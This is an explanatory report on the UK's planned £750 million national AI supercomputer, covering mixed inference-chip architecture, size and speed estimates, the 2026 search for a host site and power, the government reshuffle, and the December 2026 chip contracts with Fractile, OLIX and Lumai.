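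The simulation goes back to the spine, where it runs for twenty minutes on GPUs and ordinary processors. The agent is idle during this time. If its record stays in the inference module's fast memory, it takes up space that other users need. The software could move the record to storage and fetch it later, or delete it and have the spine process all the papers again. The best option depends on how long the simulation will take, and that information may not be available to the software.

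When the results arrive, the agent reads them, rejects eight of the ten materials and proposes new ones. It might repeat this loop fifty times. If the whole record crossed the network in both directions each time, one agent would move 4.3 terabytes (thousands of gigabytes), and a thousand similar agents would move 4.3 petabytes. Good software can avoid most of this traffic, for example by leaving a copy on the spine and sending only what has changed. It could also let the inference module read short results itself, even though the spine would read them faster.

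At the end, the group has several hundred new simulation results. It can then retrain the model on the spine, or run more precise simulations of the two best materials on the national supercomputer in Edinburgh.

### Why unlike chips are hard to combine

A program has to be translated into instructions for a particular chip, and every maker has its own instructions and libraries of fast routines. Tools such as PyTorch hide many of these differences, but fewer when a job spans many chips, as on Zenith, or uses an unusual operation. If the chip is new, few people will have written software for it.

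The data can also be incompatible. One chip might store a model's parameters as 16-bit numbers and another as 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. A model might be split across eight chips on the spine but forty on an inference module, with each chip holding a different slice. The agent's working record has to match the number format and the way the model is split, so the software may need to convert it before the second chip can use it.

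Converting numbers also introduces small rounding differences, which can change the next word a model produces and may then change the rest of the answer. A chatbot's user would never notice, but a scientist trying to repeat an experiment might, especially if the software had sent the second run to a different module.

Keeping all the hardware in use will also be a problem. An agent that reads 100,000 tokens and writes 500 needs mostly prefill, while one that reads 500 and writes 20,000 needs mostly decode. DSIT has to decide what proportion of each kind of hardware to buy years before it knows what researchers will want to do. With hundreds of changing research projects, users will some weeks queue for the spine while inference chips stand idle, or the reverse.

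Callosum, a London start-up, develops ways to run AI models efficiently on a mixture of chips. It received the first investment from the government's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund. DSIT says Callosum's approach enables the kind of system planned for AIRR, but it has not announced a contract for the company to write the new supercomputer's software. The published breakdown of the £750 million has no separate line for software. This omission is worrying because the machine depends so heavily on software, even if the hardware contracts include money for it.

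### Two opening dates

DSIT plans to open phase 1 of the supercomputer in early 2028. This phase will use up to 10 megawatts and include the novel inference chips from the advance market commitment and some additional AIRR capacity. DSIT has scheduled phase 2 for the financial year 2029/30 (April 2029 to March 2030). It will add more inference modules and bring the total to 20 to 30 megawatts.

The government's 2030 date is for the full service. On DSIT's timetable, researchers would have had part of the machine for between one and two years before that opens. The full service could open in 2029, but the public date of 2030 suggests that ministers expect it towards the end of the financial year or want to allow for delay.

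Phase 1 has the tighter schedule. Its target of early 2028 is about 20 months after the June announcement. Bristol took about as long to build Isambard-AI after the government confirmed its funding, but it had already chosen a site, needed less than 5 megawatts and bought a well-understood system from one supplier. In July 2026, DSIT had no site for the new supercomputer, wanted up to twice the power and planned to install chips that were not yet on the market.

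There is still a good technical reason to start with a smaller system. Bristol used one to find problems before its main machine arrived. Phase 1 could do the same for the mixed chips, and the results could guide the £250 million purchase for phase 2. If phase 1 opened a year late, DSIT would have to either buy the second set of chips with little experience of the first or delay phase 2 as well.

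### How big will it be?

The rough estimate of the machine's size below uses the published power and budget figures and assumes every accelerator is a large GPU. The real number of accelerators could be quite different, because £400 million of the budget is for specialised hardware whose prices and power needs are not public.

Power use gives one estimate of the number of accelerators. Isambard-AI uses up to about 0.9 kilowatts per accelerator in total, including cooling, but newer accelerators are larger and need more power. The director of the more recent Edinburgh project expects an exaflop to take 8,000 to 12,000 of the GPUs available by early 2027. The project's computer hall will have 24 megawatts, or 2 to 3 kilowatts per GPU if the machine uses all the power available. At that rate, 20 to 30 megawatts would support about 7,000 to 15,000 accelerators.

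Estimating the number of accelerators from the budget gives a somewhat higher figure. The first AIRR machines have 6,472 accelerators, according to Narayan. Sources differ on their total cost, perhaps partly because they include different numbers of years of operation. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) gives £250 million, while *ICT* (Griffith, 2024), a written answer to Parliament, gave £300 million. DSIT's later figure, which runs to 2030, is about £350 million. These totals imply an installed cost of £39,000 to £54,000 per accelerator. They include more than the chips, so they are best compared with the whole £750 million, which would buy between 14,000 and 19,000 accelerators at the same prices.

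Isambard-AI, in Bristol, can be used to check whether the two methods are compatible. At the middle price, £750 million would buy about 16,000 accelerators, which would need 15 megawatts if each used as much power as one in Isambard-AI. DSIT is asking for 20 to 30 megawatts. The 16,000 accelerators would use that much if each needed 1.2 to 1.9 kilowatts, which is somewhat less than the Edinburgh figures suggest and up to twice as much as at Bristol. A reasonable range for the finished machine is therefore 7,000 to 19,000 accelerators, most likely between 10,000 and 15,000.

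Its speed is harder to estimate because chips will improve before DSIT buys most of them. McIntosh-Smith forecast that the Bristol site would deliver ten times the performance from six times the power. Phase 2's upper limit of 30 megawatts is also six times Isambard-AI's 5 megawatts. At the same ratio of performance to power, Phase 2 would reach about 210 AI exaflops at that limit and 140 at its lower limit of 20 megawatts. Multiplying the accelerator range by the speed of Google's 2026 training chip gives a wider range, from about 90 to 240 AI exaflops.

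| | Power | Accelerators | AI exaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | Under 5 MW | 5,448 | 21 |
| Phase 1 (estimate) | Up to 10 MW | Up to about 5,000 | Up to about 70 |
| Full machine (estimate) | 20 to 30 MW | 7,000 to 19,000 | 90 to 240 |

With chips of about the 2026 generation, the new supercomputer would thus be roughly four to eleven times as fast as Isambard-AI. Chips from 2028 or 2029 could make it faster. If performance per megawatt doubled again by then, the power-based estimate would rise to 280–420 exaflops.

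AIRR may need that improvement to meet its 2025 target, which requires another 399 exaflops by 2030. If the £750 million is three quarters of the expansion's budget, the new supercomputer's proportional share is about 300 exaflops, which is above the top of the range in the table. Better chips could close the gap, as could counting 4-bit calculations instead of 8-bit ones.

### Will it be "one of the most advanced in the world"?

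The UK government promised that the new supercomputer would be "one of the most advanced in the world when deployed in 2030". "Advanced" could mean its speed or its design. The estimate supports the claim better for some comparisons than for others.

Ten times Isambard-AI's score on the Top500's 64-bit test would be 2.17 exaflops, almost level with LineShine, the Chinese machine that led the list in November 2026. But the British machine is unlikely to reach that score, because inference chips save space and power by working mainly with shorter numbers. Most of its 64-bit speed would have to come from the spine, which will get less than half of the money. The British machine will use less power than LineShine, whose published score and efficiency imply about 42 megawatts.

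Other countries will keep building supercomputers. Salmon reports that between November 2025 and November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the Top500 and Dawn from 92nd to 117th, although neither machine became slower. A computer that would be near the top of the list today could be well down it by 2030. In July 2025, the UK government said the expanded AIRR would be "vastly more powerful than the world's current leading supercomputers". This was an easier comparison, because it set a future group of machines against individual machines that already existed.

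The supercomputer's estimated AI speed is between 0.75 and 2 times that of the 9,600-chip system that Google announced in April 2026, years before the British machine is due to be complete. A cloud company can install many of these systems, so the British supercomputer will not be among the world's largest AI systems in 2030 unless the estimate is far too low.

The supercomputer has a better chance of being advanced in its design. A public machine that let researchers move an agent's work between GPUs and several new kinds of inference chip would be unusual, and it would help anyone deciding which chips to buy next. That depends on the coordinating software working well and the chips arriving on time, and a larger power supply can't guarantee either.

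## July to December 2026: the search for a site and an operator

On 17 July 2026, less than six weeks after the announcement, DSIT published a call for expressions of interest from organisations that could house and run the new supercomputer. Such a call lets a department find out who could do a job before it decides how to award it. Responses were due by 10 August. BTW Media, a technology news site, pointed out that the call involved no new money. As of 8 December, the government does not appear to have named a host, a shortlist or the organisations that applied.

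### Who could apply, and for what

A single organisation or a partnership could apply, but a research organisation had to lead any partnership. The applicant had to be based in the UK, be eligible for UKRI funding and have experience of running large computers as a national service. In practice, a commercial data-centre company could take part only as a research organisation's partner. DSIT said it set this restriction because the host would have to support complex and experimental research, and because public spending on land, buildings and power should leave the country with lasting assets.

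Few organisations clearly qualify. Bristol and Cambridge run the existing AIRR machines, and Edinburgh has run national supercomputers for decades. An evaluation of AIRR by the consultants London Economics, which the government published in November, called the speed and efficiency of the Bristol and Cambridge set-up "remarkable", Salmon reports. The praise fits Bristol better than Cambridge, whose Dawn machine was long delayed.

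DSIT wrote that the call was neither a competition nor an invitation to tender, and that a formal selection might never follow. Applicants paid their own costs. They had 24 days to answer fifteen questions in no more than 2,500 words, including 500 on the building and 250 on its electricity supply. Answers of that length are enough to rule out a weak site, but hardly enough to choose between two good ones.

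DSIT therefore planned to check the answers against its requirements, question some applicants further, and perhaps invite a shortlist to apply in a later selection process. The secretary of state would make the final choice. The government and the host would then have to agree on who would pay for the data centre.

### What the site needs besides power

Cooling is one of the largest parts of the job, because a computer turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat. A site would have to circulate about 700 litres of water a second to remove 30 megawatts of heat, if the water warmed by 10°C on its way through. According to EPCC (2026), cooling and electrical equipment take up around 70% of the Edinburgh building that will house the national supercomputer. Adding fans to an ordinary university server room would not be enough. The host also has to keep the space available for the machine's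 whole life.

The site needs a fast link to Janet, the network that connects British universities and research institutes. Transferring a petabyte of training data would take about 22 hours at 100 gigabits a second, and more than nine days at 10 gigabits. Sites that run national machines have an advantage because their users already send them large files.

DSIT asks the host for two security certificates by December 2028, or a credible plan to get them by then. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and Cyber Essentials Plus is a British scheme in which an assessor tests an organisation's basic defences. The host must also be able to meet a tougher set of rules written for supercomputers, which cover access, monitoring, staff training and the response to an attack. The certificate deadline is most of a year after phase 1 is due to open. This gives a new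 site time to put its procedures in order, but a hospital may not want to send patient scans to a machine that isn't yet certified.

Staff may be harder to find than any of these. DSIT asked applicants how they would install, test and run the novel inference chips, which nobody had yet put into service on this scale. When a chip from an established maker fails, the maker's engineers have usually seen the fault before. With a start-up's first product, the host's staff may have to work out whether the problem is in the chip, the cooling, the network or the software. They also have to plan a room for hardware whose power and cooling needs may change. Cambridge has some relevant experience from installing Intel and then AMD accelerators, but both companies are far more established than the start-ups DSIT had in mind.

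### How a large site gets its electricity

Edinburgh Airport uses 1.7 megawatts on average, according to EPCC. Phase 1 of the new supercomputer could use as much power as six such airports, and the finished machine as much as 12 to 18.

In Britain, a customer who wants this much electricity normally applies to the company that owns the local distribution network. The company checks whether its cables and substations can carry the load, then offers a price and a connection date. If the high-voltage lines that supply the area are also full, the customer has to wait for upgrades to those too. New substations and cables may need land and planning permission, and large transformers are made to order.

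Customers who accept an offer join a queue. For years, the queue ran in order of application, so a speculative scheme with no land or planning permission could hold up one that was ready to build. In 2025 the National Energy System Operator, the public body that plans Britain's electricity system, began moving to a queue that favours projects that are ready and needed. This should help a serious public project, but network companies still have to build any missing infrastructure.

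The National Audit Office's estimate of several years is the best guide to the wait for a new power connection, though waits vary greatly from place to place. Problems with power supply have already delayed a private AI data centre at Loughton, in Essex. In its 2025 compute roadmap, the UK government promised AI Growth Zones, where it would help data centres to get power and planning permission, but the call does not require the host to be in one.

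Phase 1's opening in early 2028 is the date most at risk. At Bristol, installing and testing the main system took roughly six months after the building arrived. On that basis, the new supercomputer needs a finished site with working power by about autumn 2027, less than a year after the December announcements. A conventional building would probably take too long. A contractor that started on 1 January 2027 and took the 82 weeks allowed for Edinburgh's extension would finish in late July 2028. Only an existing hall or a modular data centre could meet the date, and either would need up to 10 megawatts of power available now or very soon.

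The deadline for Phase 2 is March 2030. Three years may be enough for a new connection, especially if the host applied before the government chose it. The safest choice would therefore be a site that has 10 megawatts today and a confirmed date for the other 10 to 20. DSIT seems to have had such a site in mind, since it asked separately about current capacity and about future capacity that still lacked full consent. It also offered extra credit for power beyond the minimum.

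Edinburgh installed its 30-megawatt power supply in 2020, more than seven years before its national supercomputer is due to open. That machine will leave at most 6 megawatts free, and phase 1 may need up to 10. Bristol's Isambard-AI uses far less power than phase 2 would, so the two universities with the strongest records of building large public machines would probably both need a bigger supply.

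### The competition of 2024

The government had tried to find AIRR hosts before. In early 2024, UKRI's *Host sites for the next wave of UK government AI infrastructure* offered up to £500 million for one or more new sites, each with room for at least 2,000 GPUs. Applications closed on 13 February, and an independent panel was to score them that month and recommend winners to the technology secretary.

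| | 2024 competition | 2026 call |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Up to £500 million, including staff and power | £750 million, with running costs extra |
| Who could apply | Any type of organisation with suitable experience | Research organisations, alone or leading a partnership |
| Power | At least 3 MW by January 2026 | Up to 10 MW by early 2028; 20 to 30 MW by 2029/30 |
| Time from deadline to first required service | About 25 months, for the full service | About 17 to 19 months, for phase 1 |
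| Status | Scored applications for funding | Information gathering, with no commitment |

The 2026 timetable is tighter than the 2024 one, even though the machine is larger and the process is at an earlier stage. Applicants in 2024 could write up to about 10,500 words, four times the 2026 limit, and had to supply costs for each year.

*Durham AIRR Update* (2024), a set of slides by Basden, describes Durham University's bid. Durham proposed a new 10-megawatt data centre at Aykley Heads, a development site in the city, for about £60 million. It could have held up to 8,000 GPUs, though the university intended to install 5,000. Durham expected to have the building finished and 4 megawatts of power available by about the end of 2024, and all 10 megawatts a year later. Basden said he and his colleagues were "highly optimistic". He knew of rival bids from Cambridge, Edinburgh, Bristol, Belfast,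 two London universities (UCL and Queen Mary) and the Hartree Centre, a public computing centre in Cheshire.

Basden expected the winners to be named around 1 March 2024, but there is no sign that the government announced any. The Labour government that took office in July shelved the £500 million in August, along with the first Edinburgh exascale project. Clark's *Data Centres* (2025), a technology minister's written answer to Parliament that April, still described AIRR as just Isambard-AI and Dawn. At least eight institutions had prepared bids that led to no award, which may be one reason DSIT asked for much less writing in 2026.

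At the £6 million per megawatt in Durham's proposal, a data centre of 20 to 30 megawatts would cost £120 million to £180 million. If that came out of the £350 million set aside for established hardware and the building, £170 million to £230 million would be left for the general-purpose accelerators. The estimate is rough, since it scales up a single unbuilt proposal at 2024 prices. But it suggests that a site with power and a suitable building could save enough to buy thousands more accelerators, at the £39,000 to £54,000 per accelerator that the first AIRR machines cost.

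Durham's timetable is weaker evidence, because a university competing for money has an incentive to give an early date, and nobody tested this one. Bristol did something similar in those months, though with half the power.

### Who would control the machine

The host will run the site and be responsible for its security and reliability. The government will decide who can use the supercomputer and allocate time on it under the same policy as the rest of AIRR. It will also buy the chips through separate contracts. UKRI described almost the same division in 2024, in which DSIT would set the access policy and service standards, and the government could buy the hardware itself.

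This arrangement stops a university from treating a national machine as its own. The host's researchers would presumably have to apply for time like everyone else.

Hosting still gives a university specialist staff, closer contact with chip makers, and buildings and power that may outlast the machine. Durham hoped its AIRR data centre would also have space for the next version of COSMA, its supercomputer for cosmology. But for the 2026 call, DSIT said it would not support equipment beyond what the new supercomputer needs.

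The weakness of this arrangement is that the organisation running the machine will not have chosen its parts. If a new inference chip arrives late and needs more cooling than its maker promised, the host will have to alter the building and handle researchers' complaints, but DSIT's successor will hold the contract with the maker. Bristol's single supplier made such disputes less likely. The new supercomputer will need contracts that settle in advance who pays for such changes, and the call left these to be arranged later.

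### A new government and a divided department

By 20 July, three days after the call opened, Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister and decided to abolish DSIT, the department running the search. Jonathan Reynolds became business secretary, with science added to his job (Jones, 2026, *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*). Kendall, who had made the case for the supercomputer in June, left the government.

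DSIT's work went to several departments, although Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (2026) described the change as a merger with the business department. According to the Cabinet Office's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), science and innovation went to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models, moved to the Cabinet Office. Telecoms and the government's digital service went to the culture department. The fact sheet did not specify who would be responsible for AIRR, which is a scientific facility, a part of AI strategy and a customer for British industry.

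Ball (2026) wrote in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that the prime minister had scattered technology policy across government. Paul Nurse, president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, said in the society's *Changes to government science department* that it was essential for science to be "in no way a junior partner" in the new department.

By December, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade and the Cabinet Office appeared to be sharing the project. The business department published the evaluation of AIRR, and the two departments issued a joint announcement of the first chip contracts by Reynolds and Narayan, who had kept his job as AI minister. The business department probably holds most of the budget and the Cabinet Office most of the strategy. That would make Reynolds the obvious person to choose the host, but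 the call, as updated on 29 July, still gave the decision to the secretary of state for DSIT, which was being broken up.

The change of government may also affect which site wins. DSIT's criteria include regional distribution, and Burnham has made moving political power out of London one of his priorities. AIRR's main machines are both in the south of England, so a northern bidder could have a stronger political case than under Starmer, though it would still need enough electricity for the machine.

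### Have the new ministers confirmed the plan?

Burnham's ministers have confirmed the money in general terms. On 8 December, the Cabinet Office said in a list of achievements that the government was "advancing the £750 million commitment" to the supercomputer, but it gave no host or opening date. The July update to the call, made after Burnham took office, kept the dates of early 2028 and 2029/30, but the new ministers do not seem to have repeated either since. The web page for the AI Hardware Plan is now labelled as published by DSIT under the Starmer government. This label is standard for older documents and does not mean that Burnham has dropped the plan.

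The new government is willing to spend on AI. Before his October budget, the chancellor, John Healey, promised £165 million for protection against biological threats, £120 million more for the AI Security Institute and £60 million more for the Sovereign AI Fund, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). But the budget itself made long-term projects less secure. To help pay for defence, Healey cut every department's capital budget, the money for buildings and equipment, by a further 1% from 2027/28 to 2029/30. Coe (2026), in *The Budget*, calculates that this and an earlier 1% cut will cost the new business department about £1 billion of its £62 billion over four years.

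A 2% cut would take at most £15 million from the supercomputer if the department spread it evenly. Departments rarely do that, and delaying a project with no site is easier than breaking a signed contract. The extra cut also falls in the years when the government has to pay for most of the machine. After the first chip contracts, about £600 million of the £750 million was still uncommitted. Coe expects the department to decide in the 2027 spending review where to make its savings. By then, the host should already be preparing the site for phase 1.

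## December 2026: the first chips are bought

On 6 December 2026 the government announced contracts worth £146.8 million with three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, for the supercomputer's first chips. It had not yet named a site for the machine. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade expects the contracts to lead to 450 new jobs.

The contracts total £146.8 million, nearly all of the £150 million set aside for novel inference chips. The government has not disclosed each company's share, according to Business Quarter's *Britain awards £146.8m in AI hardware contracts* (2026). It also does not appear to have published quantities or delivery dates, and the only product it named is Lumai's Iris server. The first AIRR machines cost £39,000 to £54,000 per accelerator, including installation. At those prices, £146.8 million would buy 2,700 to 3,800 conventional accelerators,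 about half to two thirds as many as Isambard-AI has.

In June it had been unclear how much of the money was meant for British companies. RCR Wireless' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026) noted that the government had promised to buy from "innovative startups and British firms" but did not make clear whether these were the same companies. AI minister Kanishka Narayan had been clearer in *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal* (2025), the letter to a House of Lords committee in which he first set out the scheme. He wanted British chips to run alongside those of established makers. DSIT's June plan named five leading British AI hardware firms. Two of them, Oriole Networks and Salience Labs, specialise in optical networking, and the other three won the contracts.

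The state also owns part of two of its suppliers. Its Sovereign AI Fund bought a stake in OLIX in the summer, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) announced that the fund and the bank had both invested in Fractile in November. Owning shares gives the government a financial reason to want the companies' chips to pass their tests, so it matters who does the testing.

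### What the delay does to the 2028 date

DSIT had planned to award the money in the summer of 2026, so the contracts came about three months late if summer ended with August. The change of prime minister in July and the break-up of DSIT are likely causes, though the government does not seem to have given a reason. The award left just under 15 months until March 2028, a generous reading of "early 2028", instead of the 18 months that an award at the end of August would have left.

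Bristol took about six months to install and test Isambard-AI's main system. Three new kinds of hardware will probably need at least as long, so they should reach the site by about September 2027. Making an advanced chip typically takes three or four months, and packaging, testing and building the chips into servers takes perhaps another two. On these rough figures, a design needs to be ready for the factory by about April 2027 to make the opening. If the first batch had a serious fault, correcting the design and remaking the chips could take another six months.

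The lost three months probably did little harm to the designs, because the companies had private money and could keep working without a contract. They did more harm to site planning, because a host cannot settle the cooling and power supply for a room until it knows what will go in it. There is also no host yet.

Phase 1 could still open on time without the new chips, because it will also include some additional AIRR capacity. If one of the three companies is late, the most likely result is a fairly conventional computer in early 2028, with space left for the missing hardware.

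### How an advance market commitment works

A new chip company has trouble finding its first customer. Customers want to see a chip working before they order it, but the company has to pay for engineering, manufacturing and software before it has anything to show them.

An advance market commitment provides that first customer. The buyer first writes a specification, which might require a system to generate 500 tokens a second for one user from a 70-billion-parameter model within a power limit. The buyer then signs a binding promise to purchase a set quantity at a set price if the product meets the specification. The company uses the promise to raise money and builds the chip. The buyer, or a laboratory it trusts, tests the chip, and the buyer pays only if it passes.

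Narayan's letter followed this outline. The government would spend up to £100 million, a limit it later raised, once companies had passed its checks on their business and their chips had met a performance benchmark. It does not appear to have published the benchmark. The government says it wants the chips to outperform the best existing hardware, but the best hardware of 2026 will be much easier to beat than the best of 2028. If memory speed keeps rising at the pace that Ma and Patterson report for NVIDIA's GPUs between 2012 and 2022, it will increase about 1.4-fold in 15 months. A chip that reads its memory 1.5 times as fast as today's leader would then lose nearly all of its lead by the time phase 1 opens.

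If a chip fails its test, the company and its investors lose what they spent on developing it, and the government keeps its purchase money. If the company were Fractile or OLIX, taxpayers would still lose part of the value of their shares in it. The host would also have prepared power and cooling for equipment that never arrived. If a chip is late, the losses are divided similarly, but researchers also lose time.

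Contract details could change this division of risk considerably. Any advance payment would move risk from the companies to the taxpayer, while a final delivery date would stop a late supplier from tying up the money indefinitely. These terms do not seem to be public. In any case, the government bears the whole loss on a chip that passes its test but attracts no users.

The best-known advance market commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of death among young children in poor countries. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to makers whose vaccines met a set standard, and more than 150 million children received one of these vaccines over the next decade. But the first of them were already in late development. The scheme also paid only for doses that countries had asked for, whereas the chip scheme seems to have no similar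 check that what it buys is useful.

*UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector* (Ars Technica, 2025) reports that the British scheme is modelled instead on the government's purchases of COVID-19 vaccines. In several of those deals, the government paid manufacturers part of the money before their trials had finished. If the chip contracts also include early payments, taxpayers will carry more risk than under a pure advance market commitment.

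### Why memory limits inference

All three companies are trying to speed up inference, much of which is spent waiting for data. The chip rereads all of a model's parameters for every token it generates, so each token takes at least as long as the size of the model divided by the speed of the memory.

LLaMA-3 70B, for example, occupies 70 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. One Isambard-AI chip can read about 4,100 gigabytes a second from its fast memory, so reading the whole model for each token takes 0.017 seconds, or about 59 tokens a second. The arithmetic for each token, about 140 billion operations, takes only 0.00004 seconds at the chip's advertised peak. Doubling the speed of the memory would therefore nearly double the output, but doing the same for the arithmetic would make almost no difference.

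Fifty-nine tokens a second is faster than anyone reads, so it would be fast enough for a person using a chatbot. An AI agent would need 14 minutes to write 50,000 tokens for a task, not counting the time its tools take. With memory ten times as fast, it would need less than a minute and a half. A research group that runs the agent hundreds of times, changing something after each run, would notice the difference.

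Serving several users together raises the chip's total output, up to a point. With 16 users who each have a working record of 1.3 gigabytes, the chip reads about 91 gigabytes for each round of tokens, which takes 0.022 seconds. Its total output rises from 59 tokens a second to about 720, although each user now gets 45 tokens a second instead of 59.

But adding more users does not remove the limit. Each one adds about 0.0003 seconds of reading and only 0.00004 seconds of arithmetic, so reading always takes longer. The chip's fast memory also holds only 96 gigabytes, which 16 users nearly fill. A single agent that had processed 128,000 tokens would need 43 gigabytes for its record, which would not fit beside the parameters.

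### How the three companies try to get past the limit

Fractile's design does arithmetic in the same place as the memory. An ordinary GPU keeps its main memory in separate chips beside the processor, so every parameter has to move from memory to processor. Memory built into the processor is much faster but takes up a lot of space. The Bristol company Graphcore made an earlier chip of this general kind, with 0.9 gigabytes of built-in memory and an advertised read speed of 47,500 gigabytes a second.

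Holding LLaMA-3 70B would take 78 of those chips. If they all read their parts of the model at once, they would finish in about 0.00002 seconds, nearly a thousand times faster than one Isambard-AI chip. No real system could come close to that, because each layer of a model needs the results of the previous one, and the chips would spend most of their time passing those results to each other. But the calculation shows why start-ups quote such large numbers and need so many chips.

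OLIX is developing a family of inference chips, each specialised for one part of a model's work. The Cabinet Office compares them to a factory production line. An obvious way to divide the work is to use one chip for prefill and another for decode. Decode could be split further, with one chip holding the parameters, which all users share, and another holding each user's working record.

Splitting decode between two chips requires constant communication between them. LLaMA-3 70B has 80 layers, so if data had to cross from one chip to the other and back in every layer, each token would need 160 crossings. A delay of five millionths of a second per crossing would add a tolerable 0.0008 seconds per token. A delay ten times as long would add 0.008 seconds, almost half the time an Isambard-AI chip needs for the whole token.

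Lumai computes with light. Most of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying a list of numbers by a large grid of parameters and adding up the results. In an optical processor of Lumai's type, the brightness of each beam represents a number from the list, and the transparency of each pixel in a grid represents a parameter. Suppose a beam with a brightness of 0.8 hits a pixel that lets half the light through, and a beam with a brightness of 0.5 hits one that lets a fifth through. A lens directs what is left of both beams, 0.4 and 0.1, onto one sensor, which measures 0.5. This completes two multiplications and an addition with almost no delay. With a thousand beams and a million pixels, the processor can do a million multiplications at once.

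The energy goes mainly into producing the light and converting numbers to brightness and back. Brightness is also hard to control and measure exactly, so the answers contain small errors. AI models can tolerate some error, but two runs of the same experiment might not give identical results.

Lumai's optical hardware still has to load parameters from memory. A grid of a million pixels can represent only a million parameters at a time, so a model with 70 billion would need 70,000 changes of the grid for each pass. The method is worthwhile when many numbers pass through the grid between changes, as they do in prefill. The hardware therefore looks better suited to reading long documents than to writing long answers, unless the company has found a way to hold far more parameters in optical form.

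Most of the performance figures for these companies are targets.

| Company | Published target | Evidence of working hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fractile | 100 times faster than GPUs at a tenth of the cost (2024, from simulations) | DSIT described its chips as in development in June 2026 |
| OLIX | Faster, cheaper and more efficient chips, without figures | The Cabinet Office described its chips as in development in August 2026 |
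| Lumai | 50 times the performance of silicon-only accelerators at a tenth of the power (2025) | The government has chosen its Iris servers, and a public laboratory is installing its equipment |

Of the three companies, Lumai has the best evidence that its machine exists. A public test laboratory is to deploy its optical hardware, according to Photonics Online's *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology*. Fractile and OLIX may have test chips, but neither appears to have announced one in production. There seem to be no public, independent measurements of speed or power use for any of the three. Fractile's chief executive, Walter Goodwin, was expressing a hope when he said in December that British researchers would have "the most powerful AI processing in the world".

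### The argument over buying British chips

DSIT mainly argues that chips are proven in real use, and that without an early customer many British companies will struggle to get beyond a prototype. A working installation in a national supercomputer would let later buyers see how a chip performs and ask the people who run it what goes wrong. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, admitted when she announced the scheme that £100 million "sounds small compared to the billions being spent" in the US and China. She saw the scheme as a way for the government to lead in fields where Britain could be among the best.

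It is unclear how much the companies needed this help. OLIX raised $220 million early in 2026 and a further nine-figure sum in the summer. Fractile raised £165 million in May and more than £500 million in November, at a valuation above £5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million* (2026). An equal share of the December contracts would be £49 million, less than a tenth of Fractile's latest round, so Fractile would surely have carried on without it. But investors had known since November 2025 that the government planned to buy chips like these, and some may have invested partly for that reason. The contracts probably matter most to Lumai, which raised a little over $10 million in its 2025 funding round.

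Efficiency is another argument for the new chips, though electricity savings alone would not justify the price. If the chips did the work of a 3-megawatt block of GPUs with half the power, they would save about £2.6 million a year at 20 pence per kilowatt-hour. That is £13 million over five years, compared with a purchase price of £146.8 million. The larger benefit would be freeing 1.5 megawatts to run more accelerators at a site with a fixed power supply.

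The purchase would also reduce Britain's dependence on NVIDIA, but only partly. DSIT acknowledges that few places in the world make the most advanced chips and that small companies struggle to get access to them. A processor designed in Bristol may still come from a factory in Taiwan. The design work also relies partly on American companies. In the week of the contracts, Amazon Web Services offered British chip designers up to £25 million of credit on its cloud, according to the Cabinet Office. A second source of designs would help if NVIDIA raised its prices or ran short of stock, but it would help much less if the factories stopped exporting.

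Britain's experience with public AI computers gives good reason to expect delays. Dawn opened about 18 months late even though its GPUs came from Intel, one of the world's largest chip companies. A start-up making its first product has fewer engineers to send when something fails, and less influence with the factory when it needs chips urgently.

Graphcore is the closest British precedent. Founded in 2016, it designed an AI processor with a lot of memory on the chip. It raised about $700 million and was valued at nearly $2.8 billion in 2020. In 2022, it lost more than $200 million on revenue of $2.7 million. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, bought the company in 2024, reportedly for less than it had raised.

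An early government order could not have solved two of Graphcore's problems. Most AI researchers had written their programs for NVIDIA's GPUs and saw too little benefit in changing, and the largest models were outgrowing the memory on Graphcore's chips. Microsoft, an important early customer, offered the chips on its Azure cloud from 2019 but later dropped them. Supporters of the new contracts can still argue that Graphcore lacked help at home. In 2023 its chief executive, Nigel Toon, asked the government to reserve part of its supercomputing budget for British chips, but Bristol and Cambridge bought from NVIDIA and Intel.

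The new companies face a smaller software problem than Graphcore, which sold its chips largely for training, where researchers write and constantly change their own programs. For inference, the operator can prepare a few popular models, and users can send prompts and receive answers without knowing which chip produced them. This arrangement does not help a scientist who wants to alter a model's structure or study what happens inside it. Each new kind of model will also need more work from the chip company before it runs well. If that takes six months, researchers will use the GPUs in the meantime and may not come back.

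For these reasons, the purchase makes more sense as an experiment than as a way to get computing power cheaply. It takes about a fifth of the £750 million, and if the contracts make payment depend on performance, some of that money is protected if the chips fail technically. Widespread use of the chips is much less certain, but the government could make it more likely by asking researchers which models they want and including those in the test.

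### Tests before the second purchase

The government can test new chips in two places before they reach the supercomputer. One is the Scaling Inference Lab, which ARIA (the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds high-risk research) set up with £50 million and an organisation called CommonAI runs. The lab tests complete systems on realistic AI work, because a chip that performs well alone may do badly when it has to share data with a hundred others. In December 2026 the government raised its extra funding for the lab from £20 million to £25 million, and the Cabinet Office said the lab was already running real workloads on British hardware.

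The other is the AIRR Foundry, a £9.8 million test machine at Durham University, which bid in 2024 to host a much larger AIRR machine. British companies will be able to use it to demonstrate their hardware on real AI work. Like Bristol's small first system, it could expose problems early. The Cabinet Office gave no opening date, and the machine would have to be ready well before the end of 2027 to help phase 1 much.

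Both projects are also intended to promote British chips. The lab is meant to show new hardware to hyperscalers and leading AI companies, and the Durham machine to show it to customers and investors. Such demonstrations tend to feature the tasks a chip does best. The tests would be a real safeguard for taxpayers only if they included work chosen by researchers and the lab published failures as well as successes.

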